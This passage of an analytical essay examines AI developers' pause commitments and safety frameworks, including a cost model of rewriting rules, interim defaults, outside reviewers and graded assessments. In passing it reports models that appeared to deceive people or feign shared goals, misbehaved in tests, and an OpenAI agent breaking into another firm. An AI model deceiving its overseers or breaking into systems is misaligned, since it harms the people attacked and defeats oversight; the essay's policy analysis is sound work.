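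He may be right, but ASL-3 also differed from ASL-4 in having written criteria, so staff knew what they were trying to meet. One company's experience with two tiers is too little evidence to separate the effect of difficulty from that of vagueness. But written criteria for ASL-4 would at least have let Anthropic find the achievable parts, as it later did with jailbreak-hunting in its 2026 roadmap.

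A pause commitment is partly meant to make a company prepare so well that it never has to pause. If the upper tier is undefined, the company has nothing specific to prepare for. The cost model leaves out this lost preparation because it starts on the day the dangerous model arrives. Losing that preparation may be worse than losing the pauses a company avoids by rewriting its rules, and it affects well-meaning developers as much as cynical ones.

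### Possible repairs

A developer that admits it does not know what a tier requires can still set an interim default, which states what it will do in the meantime. In Karnofsky's bioweapon example, a developer that cannot yet provide the required protections "should not deploy or even store a model with the tripwire capability". Microsoft's promise to pause is also an interim default, and OpenAI's halt clause is a weaker one.

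A notice period would strengthen the default. Suppose a new standard took effect five weeks after publication, and the halt continued until then. Rewriting the rule would now cost the developer 200 plus five weeks of pausing, for a total of 700, while the honest six-week pause would cost 600. With these numbers, any notice period longer than four weeks makes rewriting more expensive than pausing. A developer could avoid the wait by publishing its standard before it had a dangerous model, as critics want. It might publish an easy standard, but outsiders would have time to object.

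A company could also set a deadline for defining the next tier. Anthropic tied its deadline for defining ASL-4 to the arrival of an ASL-3 model, which left room to argue about whether such a model had arrived. A calendar date would avoid that dispute but might come too late. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold before a deadline a year away. It would be safer to require the standard by a fixed date or when a model reaches a warning score, whichever comes first. The company would also have to say what happens if it misses the deadline.

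*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act as if they had written their rules several years ago. It suggests that someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, so the paper concludes that developers should pause. But this means choosing the trigger in hindsight. Someone in 2020 might equally have picked a capability that turned out to be harmless, and Karnofsky's warning about ill-conceived early rules also applies to imaginary ones.

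A more modest version of the idea is useful. Anyone can take a developer's standard for one tier and ask what the tier above it should at least include. Someone who asked this about OpenAI's High safeguards in 2025 would have raised monitorability before Astra existed.

Defaults and deadlines don't help if the company never finds that a model is over the threshold, so someone else has to make that determination or at least be able to check it. METR's review of Anthropic's figures shows how much an outside check can add. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group and commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. The institute also found it unclear who at Google could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

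Karnofsky is cautious about outside reviewers because they could criticise the company based on secret material, and the company could hardly respond in public without revealing it. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, since many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to the nonprofits that could do the reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help suitable reviewers emerge, for instance by committing to work with them. Public funding would avoid reliance on employees' donations, although Karnofsky doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on a particular company.

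All of these repairs have the same weakness, because a company that can delete its pause commitment can also delete the interim default, the deadline and the outside reviewer. Only someone outside the company, such as a legislature or a contractual partner, can penalize it for doing so. Karnofsky similarly wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not keep risks low for long and that governments should regulate developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves.

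### What outside assessments have found

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, asked what OpenAI's framework requires anyone to do. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for the people using it, to sort passages of the framework by the strength of their effect. The weakest passages "allow" an action, others "encourage", "discourage" or "request" one, and the strongest "demand" or "refuse" one, leaving no alternative.

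They then compared OpenAI's priorities with a published catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk. They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories, requests some research in another three, and merely allows evaluation in the remaining 18. It doesn't require evaluation in any category. They also found that the chief executive may reject or bypass the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and that the framework requests board oversight but doesn't require it.

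The title's conclusion is correct, but the method makes it almost inevitable. One of the reasons Coggins and colleagues give is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that test, no voluntary policy could require anything, however well it defined its tiers. They did find one firm rule in the document, a "refusal" that prevents the advisory group from blocking the leadership. This result is more telling, because the rule protects the people the framework is meant to restrain.

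The analysis is less convincing where it says that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities. Its evidence is that OpenAI removed the "medium" label because the label had played no practical part in the company's work, which suggests at most that OpenAI tolerates such releases.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more companies, nine in all, and grades them. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence using 37 indicators in six areas. The four indicators for safety frameworks cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes its own ranking of the frameworks. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators and gave letter grades against fixed standards, and the institute averaged the results.

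| Company | Grade for safety framework | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | 0.65 |

The other four companies had no published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The index did not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

Anthropic received the best grade for its framework a few months after removing its pause commitment. The reviewers were also grading its threat models, risk tiers and arrangements for outside review, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company would pause development. The reviewers' comments are more informative on that point. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as also having weakened or voided their pause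 pledges.

The institute found the same vagueness in the companies' calls for a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

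Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, concluded that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before OpenAI restricted work on Astra. Both assessments rely mainly on documents, so they show what the public can count on better than they predict what a company will do. That summer, OpenAI did several things that, by Coggins and colleagues' assessment, nothing had guaranteed.

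### Why a pause after a break-in proves little

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. A prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause had fallen to about 0% by April, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's slowdown in August is a counterexample only if OpenAI would not have slowed down without its halt clause, and the Hugging Face breach makes that very hard to establish.

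In the cost model, a break-in frightens the developer, which raises *h*. It also lowers the cost of pausing, because engineers have to take some systems offline for repairs regardless of the rules. If repairs alone would have taken up two of the six weeks, the rest of the pause costs only 400, and a developer with an unfinished rule accepts it once *h* is above 200 instead of 400. A developer with no rule might well do the same.

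A serious break-in can make a pause much weaker evidence that a halt clause binds a company. Suppose an observer thinks the clause is equally likely to bind the company or to have no influence on it. After a break-in, the company would probably pause either way, say with a 95% chance if the clause binds it and 85% if not. Seeing the pause should then raise the observer's confidence in the clause only from 50% to about 53%. If there had been no break-in and the chances were 70% and 10%, the same pause would raise it to about 88%. These figures are also invented, but changing them considerably would still leave a gap between the two results.

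The timing and scope of OpenAI's two-week training pause in August are some evidence that the halt clause did not cause it. The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did, because they came immediately after OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical capability and they applied to work with that model. But the company had just seen its own agents break into another firm, and it might have restricted a model with Astra's abilities even without a framework.

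Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, a similar company without the clause, cannot isolate the clause's effect because the two companies differ in so many other ways. Anthropic no longer had a general pause commitment in August, and it did not join OpenAI's pause even though its models had also misbehaved in tests. One would expect this if the clause mattered, but OpenAI also had the more notorious breach and a model that might be Critical. Anthropic then delayed training in November, although no rule required it to.

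The same difficulty applies to pauses that never happened. Anthropic never stopped training under its old policy, and critics take this as a sign that the policy was empty. But Anthropic also would never have stopped if the policy had worked perfectly, with safeguards always ready in time. Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak defences suggests that timely safeguards partly explain why there was no pause at ASL-3, while the late change to the insider-security requirement suggests that they are not the full explanation.

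A clearer test would need a company that finds a model over a costly threshold while its rules still require a halt, with no recent break-in to explain its response. OpenAI had a halt clause when it made its finding about Astra, but it had also had a recent break-in. Anthropic did not tie its November finding on AI research to any incident, but by then its policy no longer required it to stop.
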